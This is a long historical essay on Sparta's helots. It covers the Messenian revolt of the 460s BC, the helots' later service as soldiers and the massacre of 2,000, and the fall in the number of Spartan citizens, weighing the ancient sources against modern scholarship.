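Two towns of perioikoi, Thuria and Aethaea, also joined the revolt. Plutarch writes that "many" perioikoi joined, but Thucydides names only these two of their several dozen towns. The loyalty of the others mattered a great deal, because perioikoi had supplied half of Sparta's hoplites at Plataea.

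The rebels could beat Spartans in battle. Herodotus says that Aeimnestus, the Spartan who had killed the Persian commander at Plataea, later led 300 men against the whole Messenian force at Stenyclerus, in the north of the Messenian plain. He and all his men died there. Herodotus gives no date, but historians usually place the battle in this revolt. The rebels made their main stand on Ithome, a steep mountain about 800 metres high in the middle of Messenia.

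### The Athenians come and go

The Spartans could not take Ithome. According to Thucydides, the long siege had shown them how bad they were at attacking strong positions, so they called on their allies, especially the Athenians, who had a reputation for siegecraft. The island of Aegina also sent help, and the small city of Plataea sent a third of its citizens. In 427 BC, when Plataeans were on trial for their lives before Spartan judges, they reminded the Spartans of this help, but the Spartans executed them anyway.

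In Athens, the politician Ephialtes argued against rescuing Sparta, a rival, and wanted to leave it to be trampled underfoot. Cimon, who admired Sparta, urged the Athenians not to let Greece go lame or their own city lose its yoke-fellow, the other ox in the team. He won the argument and marched out with a large force of hoplites, 4,000 of them according to a joke-filled speech in Aristophanes' comedy *Lysistrata*.

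When an assault on Ithome failed, the Spartans grew afraid of their Athenian allies. They thought the Athenians were bold, inclined to revolution and foreign in origin, and feared that the rebels on the mountain might persuade them to attempt political change. The Athenians were the only allies the Spartans sent home, and the Spartans said only that they no longer needed them.

Plutarch describes two Athenian expeditions, the first successful and the second ending in this dismissal, while Thucydides mentions only one. Plutarch may have turned one expedition into two because Aristophanes credited Cimon with saving Sparta, which is hard to reconcile with the Spartans sending him away.

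Thucydides gives no sign that the Athenians had planned to change sides. But the insult led them to break off their alliance with Sparta, join its old enemy Argos, and, in 461 BC, exile Cimon for ten years.

### The surrender

The rebels finally surrendered in return for their lives. They had to leave the Peloponnese under safe conduct and never come back, and anyone caught there later would become the slave of whoever caught him. Thucydides adds that the Spartans had an old oracle from Delphi telling them to release "the suppliant of Zeus at Ithome". A god's command must have made it easier for the Spartans to grant such terms to people they regarded as slaves.

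The men left with their wives and children. The Athenians, who by now hated Sparta, settled them at Naupactus, a port on the north shore of the Corinthian Gulf which Athens had recently captured. Sparta had lost some of its farmers, who now formed an organised community of enemies across the gulf, but it kept Messenia. No ancient author records what happened to the helots there who had not joined the defenders of Ithome, though most presumably went back to handing over their masters' share of the crop.

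Historians disagree about how long the revolt lasted. Thucydides' text puts the surrender in the tenth year, and notes to another translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War* accordingly date it to 455 BC. But Thucydides describes the surrender before he describes the city of Megara going over to Athens, which most historians place around 460 BC, and he seems to have meant to describe these years in order.

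A copying mistake could explain the discrepancy. The Greek letter delta stood for four in one numeral system and ten in another, so a copyist may have turned "fourth" into "tenth". A war of about four years would also explain how Sparta could send an army to central Greece in 457 BC, where it fought the Athenians at Tanagra. Other historians keep the ten years and suppose that Thucydides finished the story of Ithome before going back to Megara. Diodorus supports them, since he also says the war lasted ten years and dates an Athenian admiral's capture of Naupactus to the mid-450s. But his chronology is weak evidence because he dates the earthquake to 469/468 BC, which most scholars consider several years too early. The shorter war fits the order of events better, but it requires changing the manuscript text.

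### Earlier revolts

Ancient writers also mention or imply earlier trouble with the helots. In *Slave revolts in Greece*, a student handout, McElduff (2015) warns that most historians are very doubtful about the surviving accounts of the Messenian wars.

| Claimed event | Main evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| War in Tyrtaeus's lifetime, seventh century BC | Tyrtaeus's own poems; a long story in Pausanias | Good for a war, uncertain for a revolt, poor for the details |
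| Revolt around 490 BC | A remark in Plato's *Laws*; an offering at Olympia; stories of refugees in Sicily | Possible, but unproven |
| Plot between the regent Pausanias and helots, 470s BC | Thucydides | Fairly good for a plot, but no rising followed |
| Unrest before the killings at Taenarum | Thucydides says that helots took refuge there | Good for the killings, none for a revolt |

Van Wees thinks the Spartans of Tyrtaeus's time saw themselves as fighting rebellious subjects, because the poet looked back to an earlier conquest by King Theopompus. But Theopompus may not have conquered the whole region, in which case some of the supposed rebels were still free people defending their land. Pausanias, who wrote some eight centuries later, gives the war a precise starting date, 685 BC, and a heroic Messenian leader named Aristomenes.

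The revolt near 490 BC would have coincided with the battle of Marathon, where the Athenians defeated a Persian invasion and the Spartans arrived a day late. A speaker in Plato's *Laws* suggests that a war with the Messenians, or perhaps something else, had delayed them. Herodotus says instead that religious law forbade them to march before the full moon. He wrote a lot about Sparta in these years but didn't mention a revolt, which counts against there having been one.

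Van Wees nevertheless accepts that there was a revolt around 490. He argues that many details of Pausanias's story don't fit the seventh century, and that any that are true must come from the aftermath of that revolt. Pausanias also connected a Spartan offering at Olympia with a Messenian revolt, and the offering's lettering suits the early fifth century. But lettering can't date an object to within a decade, and the inscription doesn't mention a war.

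The plot of the 470s involved a different Pausanias, the Spartan regent who had commanded at Plataea. According to Thucydides, he offered helots freedom and citizenship if they joined him in a revolt. Some helots informed on him, but the ephors would not act against a Spartiate on their word. Unlike the other cases, this one depended on a member of the ruling group willing to lead the helots.

### Why the Messenians could fight together

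Bought slaves in Greece almost never revolted. In *Large Scale Slave Revolts in Ancient Greece*, Vujčić (2023) defines a revolt as at least hundreds of people, mostly slaves, fighting the authorities and not just escaping. He finds no such revolt by bought slaves in the fifth and fourth centuries BC. More than 20,000 slaves fled from the Athenians after 413 BC, but they did not form an army. He finds only three fairly certain revolts of bought slaves in Greece, all in the second century BC or just after, and a fourth, on the island of Chios, that may be partly fiction.

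Ste. Croix thought the explanation was simple. The helots all spoke Greek, while bought slaves came from many different peoples and often could not speak to one another well enough to organise.

Cartledge gave a fuller explanation based on the work of Eugene Genovese, a historian of slavery in the Americas. Genovese thought revolts were more likely where masters were absent and culturally remote, where there was hunger or economic distress, where slaves lived in groups of one or two hundred, where the ruling class was divided or at war, and where slaves heavily outnumbered free people. Revolts were also more likely if most of the slaves had been born free in Africa, if slaves could develop their own leaders, and if runaways had places to hold out. Not all of these conditions were necessary.

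The Messenians met most of the conditions for revolt. Their masters lived across the mountains, they had large villages and probably their own village leaders, and they outnumbered the Spartiates. They could also take refuge on Mount Ithome. The earthquake killed citizens and threw the rest into confusion, suddenly weakening the masters as a war or a split among them might have done elsewhere. Hodkinson thinks Cartledge's comparison explains why these helots could revolt when bought slaves could not.

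The condition about birth fits the helots badly, because most came from families that had been unfree for generations. In the Americas, as in the Greek revolts that Vujčić studied, newly enslaved people were usually readier to fight. Settled life may have made up for this. People who had grown up in the same village knew whom to trust, and whole families could go to Ithome together.

Vujčić objects that Cartledge treats the distinction between Greeks and barbarians too much like the racial divide in the Americas. He also tests Genovese's list against actual revolts of bought slaves and finds most of the conditions missing or impossible to check. In Attica, for example, slaves rose without a famine and without outnumbering the free population. Because Vujčić deliberately leaves the helots out, his criticism weakens Cartledge's explanation of why Athenian slaves stayed quiet more than it weakens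 Cartledge's explanation of the Messenian revolts.

He proposes four conditions of his own: large numbers, concentration in one place, desperation and an unusual event to start the violence. The silver mines at Laurium in Attica show why the triggering event matters. At least 10,000 slaves worked there in dreadful conditions in the classical period and, as far as anyone knows, never revolted. Around 135 BC, after news arrived of a huge slave revolt in Sicily, more than a thousand of the miners rebelled. The authorities crushed them quickly. A generation later, the miners killed their guards and seized the fortified hill at Sunium, from which they raided the countryside for a long time.

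Terrain also affected how long rebels could last. On tiny Delos, they had nowhere to go. On Chios, if the core of the story is true, runaways held a mountain stronghold until the citizens agreed to supply them in return for peace. The rebels on Ithome were in much the same position as those on Chios. They had failed to take Sparta, but they could hold a mountain until their masters preferred a bargain to more fighting. The earthquake explains the timing of their revolt, and their numbers and villages help explain why it lasted for years.

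### How old was Messenian identity?

Thucydides wrote that people came to call all the rebels Messenians because most had Messenian ancestors. On a traditional reading, the helots had passed down the memory of their lost country for some two centuries, and the earthquake gave them a chance to win it back.

Luraghi doubts this. He argues that the people of the region had no common identity before the Spartan conquest, and that the rebels became Messenians in the course of breaking away from Sparta. Many of the region's inhabitants were perioikoi, free townsmen whose speech, cults and pottery were thoroughly Laconian, and some of them joined the revolt. If Luraghi is right, the rebel perioikoi and helots needed a name they could share, and "Messenian" became that name. An older explanation, in the notes to a 1919 translation of Thucydides, is that the perioikoi were themselves mostly descended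 from the country's earlier inhabitants. The two groups would then have a common ancestry, but nobody can show this for the perioikoi of Thuria or Aethaea.

Jonathan Hall's work gives Luraghi some support. The review *Helots and Their Masters in Laconia and Messenia* reports his finding that "Messenians" in fifth-century texts and inscriptions usually meant the exiles. The exiles called themselves Dorians, as the Spartans did, while the helots still in Messenia seem to have claimed descent from the people who lived there before the Dorians. An old and unified national tradition would probably not have produced such different claims about ancestry.

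However, some evidence suggests that the Messenians were seen as a distinct group before the earthquake. Tyrtaeus already knew of a place called Messene. Aristotle also mentioned a treaty in which the people of Tegea, Sparta's northern neighbour, promised to expel Messenians from their land. Many historians date the treaty to the middle of the sixth century BC, which would mean that Sparta regarded Messenians as a distinct and troublesome group long before the earthquake. Others date it to after the revolt, when it would only have kept the exiles from returning.

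In *Agreste genus*, Kennell leaves open whether the Messenians' collective identity was "invented or genuine", but thinks the Laconian helots had nothing like it. Even a recent identity could have given the exiles at Naupactus a reason to go on fighting Sparta after the surrender. The revolt may not have needed one to begin. Neighbours who shared a language and a grievance could act together without believing they belonged to an ancient nation, and if Plutarch is right, helots near Sparta did so too.

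### The treaty of 421 BC

In 425 BC, during the Peloponnesian War, Athens fortified Pylos, on the coast of Messenia, and the exiled Messenians of Naupactus sent men to garrison it. These men, who spoke the local dialect, raided the country, and helots began to desert to them.

Athens and Sparta made peace in 421 BC and soon afterwards formed a fifty-year alliance. It required the Athenians to help Sparta with all their strength "should the slave population revolt". Sparta made no matching promise about Athens's slaves. Cartledge observes that nobody in Greece treated any other unfree population as a collective danger of this kind.

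The clause addressed both of Sparta's worries from the 460s. It promised Athenian help in another siege like that of Ithome, and it committed Athens, the most likely protector of rebel helots, to fight against them. But it depended on Athenian goodwill, which soon ran out. Later in 421 the Athenians withdrew the Messenians and runaway helots from Pylos at Sparta's request, but in the winter of 419/418 BC they accused Sparta of breaking its oaths and sent helots back there to raid.

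Aristotle wrote that the helots were like an enemy constantly waiting for the Spartans' misfortunes. As far as we know, they did not revolt in 479 BC, when most of the citizen army was far from home. They revolted after the earthquake struck Sparta itself, and Sparta contained them with outside help. Allied troops reinforced the siege, most of the perioikoi stayed loyal, and Athens gave the last rebels somewhere to go. In 370/369 BC, by contrast, a foreign army entered Messenia to free it.

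## Helots as soldiers, 425–369 BC

Before the 420s, most helots who served in war were attendants or light troops. Over the next half-century, Sparta gave thousands of helots a hoplite's shield and spear, sent some as far as Thrace, Sicily and Asia Minor, and freed many in return for their service.

### Pylos and Sphacteria

When the Athenians fortified Pylos in 425 BC, the Spartans put 420 hoplites and their helot attendants on Sphacteria, the island at the mouth of the bay. The Athenian fleet then beat the Spartan ships and cut the island off. Thucydides writes that the Spartans called for volunteers to smuggle ground corn, wine and cheese to the trapped men, offering high prices and promising freedom to any helot who succeeded.

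Helots were the keenest to try to get past the Athenian blockade. They set out from various parts of the Peloponnese and landed by night on the seaward side, preferably when a strong onshore wind kept the Athenian warships from anchoring there. They ran their boats aground without worrying about damage, because the boats had an agreed value in money. The Athenians caught everyone who tried it in calm weather. Divers also swam in underwater, dragging skins filled with crushed linseed and poppy seed in honey.

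The blockade lasted 72 days, and for about 50 of them the garrison lived on smuggled food. The Athenians then stormed the island and took 292 prisoners, about 120 of them Spartiates. Thucydides does not mention whether the helots who had earned their freedom received it.

Meanwhile, other helots were deserting to the Messenian exiles who raided from Pylos. As Thucydides explains in his *History*, the Spartans had never faced this kind of warfare, and they feared that revolution would spread. They hated to show their worry, but they sent one embassy after another to Athens to ask for Pylos and the prisoners back, and the Athenians kept asking for more.

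Athens agreed in 421 BC to take the deserters out of Pylos. Thucydides reports that it settled them, along with the Messenians, at Cranii on the island of Cephallenia instead of returning them to their masters. Sparta was now competing with Athens for its own helots, and both sides were offering them freedom.

### The killing of the 2,000

Thucydides describes the killing while explaining why the Spartans were glad to send some helots to a distant war in 424 BC. On an earlier occasion, which he does not date, they had invited the helots to pick out the men who claimed to have fought best against the enemy, so that Sparta could free them. The offer was a test, because the Spartans thought that the first to claim their freedom would be the most spirited and the most likely to rebel. The helots selected about 2,000 men, who put on garlands and went round the temples to celebrate. Soon afterwards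 the Spartans killed them, and "no one ever knew how each of them perished".

The test helped because Sparta could not otherwise tell which of its many thousands of helots might lead a revolt, and those men had every reason to hide it. The krypteia could pick out strong men in the fields, but it couldn't see courage or ambition. The offer of freedom made the most dangerous men identify themselves, because helots who had done nothing brave, or who were content with their lives, would not come forward. Since the helots chose the men themselves, their choices also showed the Spartans whom other helots respected.

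The test was still crude. On Scheidel's most cautious population estimate, the victims would have been about one in ten adult helot men, and most of them can't have been plotting anything.

Once helots suspected the deception, they would also have had to consider that any new offer of freedom might be another trap, and the men with the best war records had the most to fear. Secrecy would have limited this damage, but the families of 2,000 men must have noticed that they had not come home. Perhaps the Spartans let the families think the men had gone to serve abroad, though no source mentions this.

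Paradiso (2017), in *Spartan Suspicions and the Massacre, Again*, considers this the strongest reason to doubt Thucydides. Sparta could hardly have enrolled the victims' friends and relatives as volunteers within a few years, or even a few decades, of the massacre. Helots risked their lives to feed the men on Sphacteria in 425 BC. A year later Spartiates gave hoplite weapons to 700 helots and must have spent weeks or months training them. Paradiso suspects that the Spartans killed a smaller number, and that one side or the other exaggerated the story as propaganda.

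The seriousness of this objection depends on when the massacre happened. Historians have proposed the 470s or 460s, the years between 451 and 447, and shortly before 424. The earliest dates would put it near the regent Pausanias's plot with the helots or the revolt after the earthquake, when Sparta had an obvious motive, and would leave a generation for memories to fade. A date just after the loss of Sphacteria fits the fear that Thucydides describes. It also removes the problem of the food-runners, who would have volunteered before the massacre, but it leaves very little time before the 700 marched north.

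Even then, the objection assumes that the 700 had a choice. Thucydides calls the food-runners volunteers, but he writes only that the Spartans sent the 700. Helots who no longer trusted Sparta might still have obeyed an order to march, particularly if it took them away from where the others had disappeared.

The Spartans would also have had trouble killing 2,000 men, many of whom had been to war, and hiding the bodies without anyone finding out. David Harvey, who accepts the story, calculated that 2,000 people would fill 40 buses. Ephorus may have noticed the difficulty, because in his version the leading Spartans killed each man secretly in his own house.

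The archaeologist Petros Themelis suggested that the Spartans threw them into a chasm near the village of Trypi, about 12 km north-west of Sparta. The chasm is probably the Kaiadas, where Sparta disposed of criminals and prisoners of war. Researchers have identified the bones of at least 46 people there, mostly men between 18 and 35, and one skull fragment had a bronze arrowhead in it.

The chasm was probably large enough to hold 2,000 bodies. Paradiso cites a calculation that a body weighing 60 kg occupies about 0.06 cubic metres, so 2,000 would take up about 120. The chasm is around 50 metres long, 18 to 25 metres high and 1.5 to 3.5 metres wide. Even the smallest figures give a volume of roughly 1,350 cubic metres if the sides were straight, though they are not. The bigger obstacles were that falling bodies would have caught on the ledges and blocked the narrow places, and that the men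 still waiting at the top would have realised what was happening and fought back or run.

Paradiso concludes that if there was a large massacre, the Spartans must have divided the men into groups and killed them in different places. That would fit Thucydides' phrase "each of them". But every extra group would have meant more witnesses, and helot families lived all over the countryside around Sparta.

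These difficulties cast more doubt on the perfect secrecy than on the killing itself. Thucydides may have meant only that nobody he could ask knew the details. Still, no independent source confirms the killing. Plutarch repeats the story but cites Thucydides, and Ephorus seems to have been correcting Thucydides, so the number depends on one careful historian who complained about how secretive the Spartans were. It is quite believable that Sparta lured some of its best helot fighters to their deaths, but the figure of 2,000 is much less certain.

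If the massacre happened, it was probably not Sparta's usual way of treating helots who fought for it, and on this point Whitby has a better case than Cartledge. Several ancient authors describe Sparta freeing helots who had served it, and none records a second false offer of freedom. Paradiso adds that Thucydides joined two policies that do not belong together, arming helots and massacring them. Thucydides attributes both to the same fear, but arming a helot and sending him to war requires some trust in him.

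### Brasidas's men and the neodamodeis

In 424 BC the Spartan general Brasidas led the 700 helots north, along with about 1,000 mercenaries hired in the Peloponnese, to help cities in and around Thrace revolt from Athens. They spent three years there, during which Brasidas captured the important Athenian colony of Amphipolis and later died defending it.

Thucydides reports that when the survivors came home in 421 BC, the Spartans voted to free these helots and let them live wherever they liked. The helots remained free, but the Spartans soon overrode their choice of where to live and settled them at Lepreum, on the border with Elis, a neighbour with which Sparta had quarrelled.

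At about the same time, the Spartans took away the political rights of the citizens who had surrendered on Sphacteria, because they feared these men might attempt a revolution. They later restored those rights, but for a while Sparta trusted armed former helots on a disputed frontier more than it trusted some of its own citizens in office.

Brasidas's men shared Lepreum with the neodamodeis, helots whom the state had freed, mostly to serve as soldiers. Cartledge translates the name literally as "newly smelling of the *damos*", the Spartan word for the people. Despite the name, the neodamodeis never became full citizens, according to the World History Encyclopedia, which cites Hesychius's late ancient dictionary.

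Nobody knows how Sparta created the neodamodeis. According to MDWiki's *Neodamodes*, Jean Ducat thought their status largely followed the terms Sparta had set for Brasidas's men. Thucydides, however, mentions the neodamodeis at Lepreum as if they were already a separate group. Some of them could have been food-runners from 425 BC, which would mean Sparta had kept its promise to them, but this is only a guess.

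Ancient writers mention armed helots and freedmen in many campaigns after this. The main ones show how widely Sparta used them.

| Date (BC) | Helots or freedmen | Where they served | Who went with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 424–421 | 700 helots | Thrace | About 1,000 mercenaries |
| 418 | Brasidas's men and neodamodeis, number unknown | Mantinea, in the Peloponnese | The main Spartan army and allies |
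| 413 | 600 helots and neodamodeis | Sicily | Other allied troops |
| About 400 | 1,000 neodamodeis | Asia Minor | About 4,000 Peloponnesian allies |
| 396 | 2,000 neodamodeis | Asia Minor | 30 Spartiates and 6,000 allies |
| 370 | A garrison of freed helots | Oeum, on Laconia's northern border | About 400 exiles from Tegea |
| 370/369 | More than 6,000 helot volunteers | Sparta | Citizens, mercenaries and allies |

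At Mantinea, just before the armies met, King Agis ordered the troops on his left wing, including former helots who had fought under Brasidas, to move further left. They obeyed, but the two Spartiate officers he told to fill the gap with their companies refused. The enemy poured through and drove the left wing back to the baggage wagons. Sparta won the battle anyway and exiled the two officers for cowardice.

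A storm blew the force bound for Sicily off course to Libya in 413 BC. The men got ships and pilots from the Greek city of Cyrene, helped another Greek city on that coast fight off a siege, and then sailed on to Sicily. They had a Spartiate commander, but they were far from anyone who could have punished them for staying in Africa.

The expedition of 396 BC depended most heavily on freedmen. According to Xenophon's history of Greece, *Hellenica*, the general Lysander persuaded King Agesilaus to offer to fight the Persians in Asia if Sparta gave him 30 Spartiates, 2,000 freed helots and 6,000 allied troops. The Spartans agreed. The 30 Spartiates served as the king's officers and advisers, and there were more than 60 freedmen for each of them. By comparison, Sparta had sent 5,000 Spartiates to fight a Persian army at Plataea in 479 BC.

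Sparta made this arrangement only a year or so after an informer, describing Cinadon's conspiracy, had listed freedmen among the people who would gladly eat the Spartiates raw. Sparta was short of citizens, and a citizen who died in Asia was much harder to replace than a freed helot. Freedmen were also useful after a battle. In 395 BC Theban envoys complained to the Athenians that Sparta was appointing helots as governors over free Greek cities. The envoys were trying to start a war and surely exaggerated, but their complaint would have made little sense if freedmen had held no positions of trust.

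### The volunteers of 370/369 BC

When Thebes and its allies invaded Laconia, freed helots in the garrison at Oeum, on one of the invasion routes, were among the first to face them. According to Xenophon, the garrison's Spartan commander, Ischolaus, could have stopped anyone from getting up the pass by holding its difficult part, but he stayed in the village because he wanted its people's help. His men were winning the hand-to-hand fighting when the Arcadians climbed onto the houses and attacked them from the flank and rear. Ischolaus and nearly all his troops were killed.

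The invaders soon came close to Sparta, which had no walls. Xenophon describes the few Spartiates standing guard at intervals around the city. The authorities promised freedom to any helot who enlisted and took part in the war. More than 6,000 reportedly enrolled. When the Spartans saw so many of them drawn up together, they feared the volunteers as well as the enemy.

The Spartans were willing to arm thousands of helots against the Thebans, but they wanted enough other soldiers present to deal with the helots if necessary. They felt safer when mercenaries from Orchomenus stayed loyal and troops arrived from Phlius, Corinth, Epidaurus, Pellene and other cities.

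Plutarch's *Agesilaus* (1917 translation) records that many of the helots and perioikoi enrolled in the army deserted to the enemy. This discouraged the rest so much that Agesilaus had servants go to the men's quarters before dawn each day and hide the deserters' weapons to conceal how many had left. Xenophon mentions none of this, but he admired Agesilaus and left out worse embarrassments, including the liberation of Messenia.

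If Plutarch is right, the deserters slipped away without their weapons. They wanted to get out of Sparta's army, and perhaps out of Sparta's power, but they did not go over to the Thebans as an armed force or attack the Spartans beside them.

Helots in Laconia took different sides that winter. Kennell thinks that most of those who joined the Thebans as they advanced on Sparta must have been Laconian, while thousands of others volunteered to fight for Sparta. Nobody recorded what became of the volunteers. Sparta may have freed them all, but the story of the 2,000 makes it unwise to assume so.

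### Why no armed unit changed sides

No surviving source reports that a helot unit in Spartan service mutinied in the field or defected to the enemy. This is surprising, given how readily unarmed helots fled to Pylos and how long the rebels of the 460s had fought on Mount Ithome.

Freedom was an obvious reason to stay loyal. Brasidas's men were freed only after three years of fighting, and the volunteers of 370/369 BC had to take part in the war to earn their freedom. A helot who deserted might also become free, but he would be depending on a foreign army that could go home and leave him to his masters. By 370 Sparta had been freeing soldiers for fifty years, so its promise was probably more believable than it had been in the 420s.

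The promise of freedom explains less well why the neodamodeis stayed, because they seem usually to have been free before they set out. The 2,000 who went to Asia already were. They may have stayed because service gave them pay, plunder and a position above other helots. A general revolt would have freed their relatives, but the neodamodeis could have lost what they had already gained, so their interests were no longer quite the same as those of the helots still working the land.

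Distance must have mattered as well. Thucydides makes clear that the Spartans wanted the 700 out of the country, and a mutiny in Thrace could not have started a revolt in Messenia. But distance would also have made desertion easier, because Athens had good reason to welcome deserters and other employers wanted trained hoplites. Nor can distance explain why the garrison at Oeum fought, since it was on Laconia's own border. Those men may have had no chance to surrender once the Arcadians surrounded them, but by Xenophon's account they had already fought hard and skillfully by then.

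Many helot soldiers presumably had families in Laconia or Messenia, whom the Spartans could have punished. This would have given a man serving in Thrace or Sicily a strong reason to obey. But no ancient author mentions such a threat, and we do not know whether a freedman's wife and children became free with him. The helots who deserted to Pylos also had relatives, so fear for family did not deter everyone.

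Helots in Sparta's service usually fought beside mercenaries, allies or citizens, who might have put down a mutiny. This is the only explanation for why they didn't mutiny that an ancient author comes close to stating, since Xenophon directly connects the Spartans' relief in 370/369 BC with the arrival of other troops. It may also explain why unhappy helots deserted one at a time. A man could slip away alone at night, but to mutiny he had to trust hundreds of comrades and then defeat the soldiers camped around them.

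Poor evidence could account for some of the silence. The University of Colorado's *Defying the Greek ideal* describes Peter Hunt's argument that ancient writers greatly understated the role of slaves in Greek warfare because the Greeks did not want to admit that people they despised could be good soldiers. Herodotus, for instance, mentions the helots who died at Thermopylae in 480 BC only in a story about how the Persian king displayed the bodies. *Helots at Thermopylae*, an article on the passage, lists several scholars who reject even this episode.

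But this prejudice would have led writers to leave out the helots' bravery, not their treachery. A helot regiment that betrayed its officers would have confirmed what many Greeks already believed about slaves. Xenophon might have kept quiet about such a betrayal to protect Sparta's reputation, but Thucydides had no loyalty to Sparta. He followed Brasidas's campaign closely because he was an Athenian commander in the area and went into exile after failing to save Amphipolis. He would probably have heard of a serious mutiny among the 700. We can be less sure that no mutiny went unrecorded among the later freedmen in Asia, because Xenophon is the main witness there.

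## The shrinking citizen body and the conspiracy of Cinadon

Sparta armed helots partly because it was running out of Spartiates, its full citizens. Herodotus puts their number at about 8,000 in 480 BC. This is a round number from a speech he wrote for Demaratus, an exiled Spartan king advising the Persians, but it fits the 5,000 Spartiates he counts at Plataea a year later.

In 371 BC a Theban army beat the Spartans at Leuctra, in central Greece. Only 700 Spartiates fought there and 400 of them died, according to Xenophon's figures as reported by Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Hawkins points out that Sparta sent four of its army's six divisions, which suggests that all six had about 1,050 citizens in the same age range. Including older men, Sparta probably had between 1,300 and 1,500 citizens.

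Aristotle, writing later in the fourth century, said that the number of citizens had fallen below 1,000, although the country could have supported 1,500 cavalry and 30,000 hoplites. He thought that Sparta collapsed after a single defeat and that "the want of men was their ruin". The Ancient History Sourcebook reprints this criticism from the *Politics* as *On the Lacedaemonian Constitution, c. 340 BCE*.

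A fall from 8,000 to 1,500 in 109 years averages about 1.5% a year. At that steady rate, the citizen body halves every 45 years. It would have lost about 120 men in the first year and just over 20 in the last.

The decline in citizen numbers may have sped up after about 399 BC. Fornis (2007), *La conjura de Cinadón*, estimates that Sparta had fewer than 3,000 citizens around that date. If it had 3,000, the number fell by about 1.2% a year before then and 2.4% a year afterwards. If it had 2,500, the two rates were much closer, at 1.4% and 1.8%.

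### Mess dues and land

Aristotle thought that taking citizenship away from men who could not pay their mess dues defeated the purpose of the common meals, which the lawgiver had meant for everyone. He preferred the Cretan system, in which public land and tribute paid for the meals, so no Cretan lost his rights by becoming poor.

Every Spartiate owed the same dues, but their estates were unequal. Plutarch wrote that Lycurgus had divided the land into 9,000 equal lots, which would have kept every citizen able to meet his dues if families could neither split nor lose them. Many historians now suspect that reformers of the third century BC invented these lots to make their own plans look traditional. In the classical period some Spartans were rich enough to breed teams of horses and win the chariot race at Olympia repeatedly.

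Aristotle wrote that Spartan custom made it shameful to buy or sell an inheritance, but the law let anyone give land away or leave it to whomever he liked. Land therefore changed hands almost as freely as if people had sold it. Many daughters were heiresses, dowries were large, and women held nearly two-fifths of the land. Aristotle blamed this partly on Spartan women's love of luxury. His description of the inheritance rules is more useful than this moral explanation, which deserves little weight because he disliked seeing women with power.

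Such rules could reduce the number of citizens even when families had enough sons to replace their fathers. Suppose a man needs 12 hectares to pay his dues and feed his household, and three citizens own 20, 20 and 40 hectares. The first has two sons, who inherit 10 hectares each and can't pay their dues. The second has only a daughter, who inherits his land and marries the third man's only son. Only one of the three sons is still a citizen, and he and his wife own 60 of the 80 hectares.

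Kennell describes a vicious circle in which land passed to fewer owners, more men failed to pay their mess dues, some messes presumably closed, and still more land went to those who were left. He is writing mainly about the century after Leuctra, when the loss of Messenia had made matters worse, but the rules were much the same before the battle.

Men could also lose their rights for cowardice, though after Leuctra Sparta had so few citizens left that it suspended the penalty for the survivors. Poverty was probably a much more common reason, and unlike cowardice it also affected a man's sons.

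### Earthquake, war and births

Even a very high death toll in the earthquake of about 464 BC would leave much of the later decline unexplained. If Sparta still had 8,000 citizens just before the earthquake and 1,500 in 371 BC, the yearly fall after the earthquake would have been as follows.

| Citizens killed in the earthquake | Survivors | Yearly fall from 464 to 371 BC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 1.8% |
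| A third | 5,300 | 1.4% |
| Half | 4,000 | 1.0% |

A population that has lost a third of its people recovers in about eighty years if it grows by half a per cent a year. The number of Spartiates kept falling instead, so something must have prevented a recovery.

Doran, in *Demographic Fluctuation and Institutional Response in Sparta*, blames the shrinking of the citizen body on the Spartans' unusual customs of marriage and child-rearing. He thinks these worked well enough until the earthquake, but were badly suited to rebuilding the population afterwards. According to Plutarch, for example, young husbands went on living in barracks and visited their wives in secret, and elders inspected newborn babies and rejected the weak ones. Doran complains that historians who stress demotion, or who think rich families deliberately had few children, have paid too little attention to these customs.

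War may also have shrunk the citizen body. *Attrition-based Oliganthrôpia Revisited* (2020) uses a model that includes recorded casualties to refine an earlier argument that battle losses were the main cause. It suggests that Sparta's numbers fell sharply early in the fifth century and never recovered, and concludes more cautiously that warfare "may have been an integral cause".

Between 480 and 371 BC the citizen body shrank by about 6,500 men. Ancient writers record far fewer citizen deaths than that in battles before Leuctra, including about 300 at Thermopylae and 91 at Plataea. These records understate the effect of war, because many deaths surely went unrecorded and a man who died at 22 usually left no sons. But young men coming of age should have replaced at least some of the dead.

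The Spartans worried that too few children were being born. Aristotle reports that a father of three sons was exempt from military service, and a father of four from all public burdens. *Spartańska oliganthropia* (2002), a Polish article on the shortage of men, lists penalties for staying single, marrying late and marrying badly. Old bachelors could not watch one of the main festivals and had to march in winter so that everyone could laugh at them.

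Aristotle saw that the rewards for large families worked against the rules on citizenship. Because land was so unequally divided, he wrote, having many children would leave many of them poor. A father with 20 hectares who raised four sons would leave them 5 hectares each. If he wanted a son who could pay the dues required for citizenship, he did better to have only one, but the family could then die out if that son died of illness or in battle.

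Property also made the other losses harder to repair. When a man died in the earthquake or in battle without a son, his land could go to a daughter who married another landowner, leaving one citizen with land that had supported two. So Aristotle's explanation seems the best of the four, although it needs the others. Unequal property can explain both why some families had few sons and why the sons of others lost their rights. The inferiors are evidence that some citizens were demoted. But nobody counted them, so we can't say how many of the missing 6,500 were dead or unborn and how many were still living in Sparta without a vote.

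### Why Sparta did not make more citizens

Sparta could have given citizenship to many trained men, including inferiors, perioikoi and freed helots. Aristotle reports a tradition that the early kings gave citizenship to foreigners and so never ran short of men, despite their losses in war.

*The Sparta Game* (Ober and Weingast 2016) suggests that Sparta had once greatly enlarged its citizen body. In this reconstruction, a small group of rich landowners faced defeat in the seventh or early sixth century BC and needed more soldiers, so they offered poorer Spartans land and helots in Messenia. The rich kept their old estates in Laconia, because the land they gave away was taken from the Messenians. There is little direct evidence for this bargain, but it would explain why Sparta never enlarged the citizen body this way again. By the fifth century Sparta had no newly conquered land to hand out,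 and new citizens could have received farms only from existing citizens.

They also offer a theory of why the system lasted so long. They argue that a ruling group is stable when each member's share of the proceeds matches the harm he could do by fighting the others. Hoplites who fought in the same line were about equally dangerous, so they had to receive equal shares. Sparta left their estates unequal but made everyone eat the same food and live plainly in public, at a level the poorest member could afford. Any serious redistribution would have upset this balance, so the regime could not stop its decline even when everyone could see it.

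The theory works less well for the men who dropped out. Ober and Weingast say that a man who could no longer contribute on equal terms had to leave, because equal shares went only to men of equal fighting value. But a man who could no longer supply his barley still knew how to fight. By demoting him, Sparta created the kind of person their theory treats as dangerous, someone with a soldier's training and no share in the proceeds.

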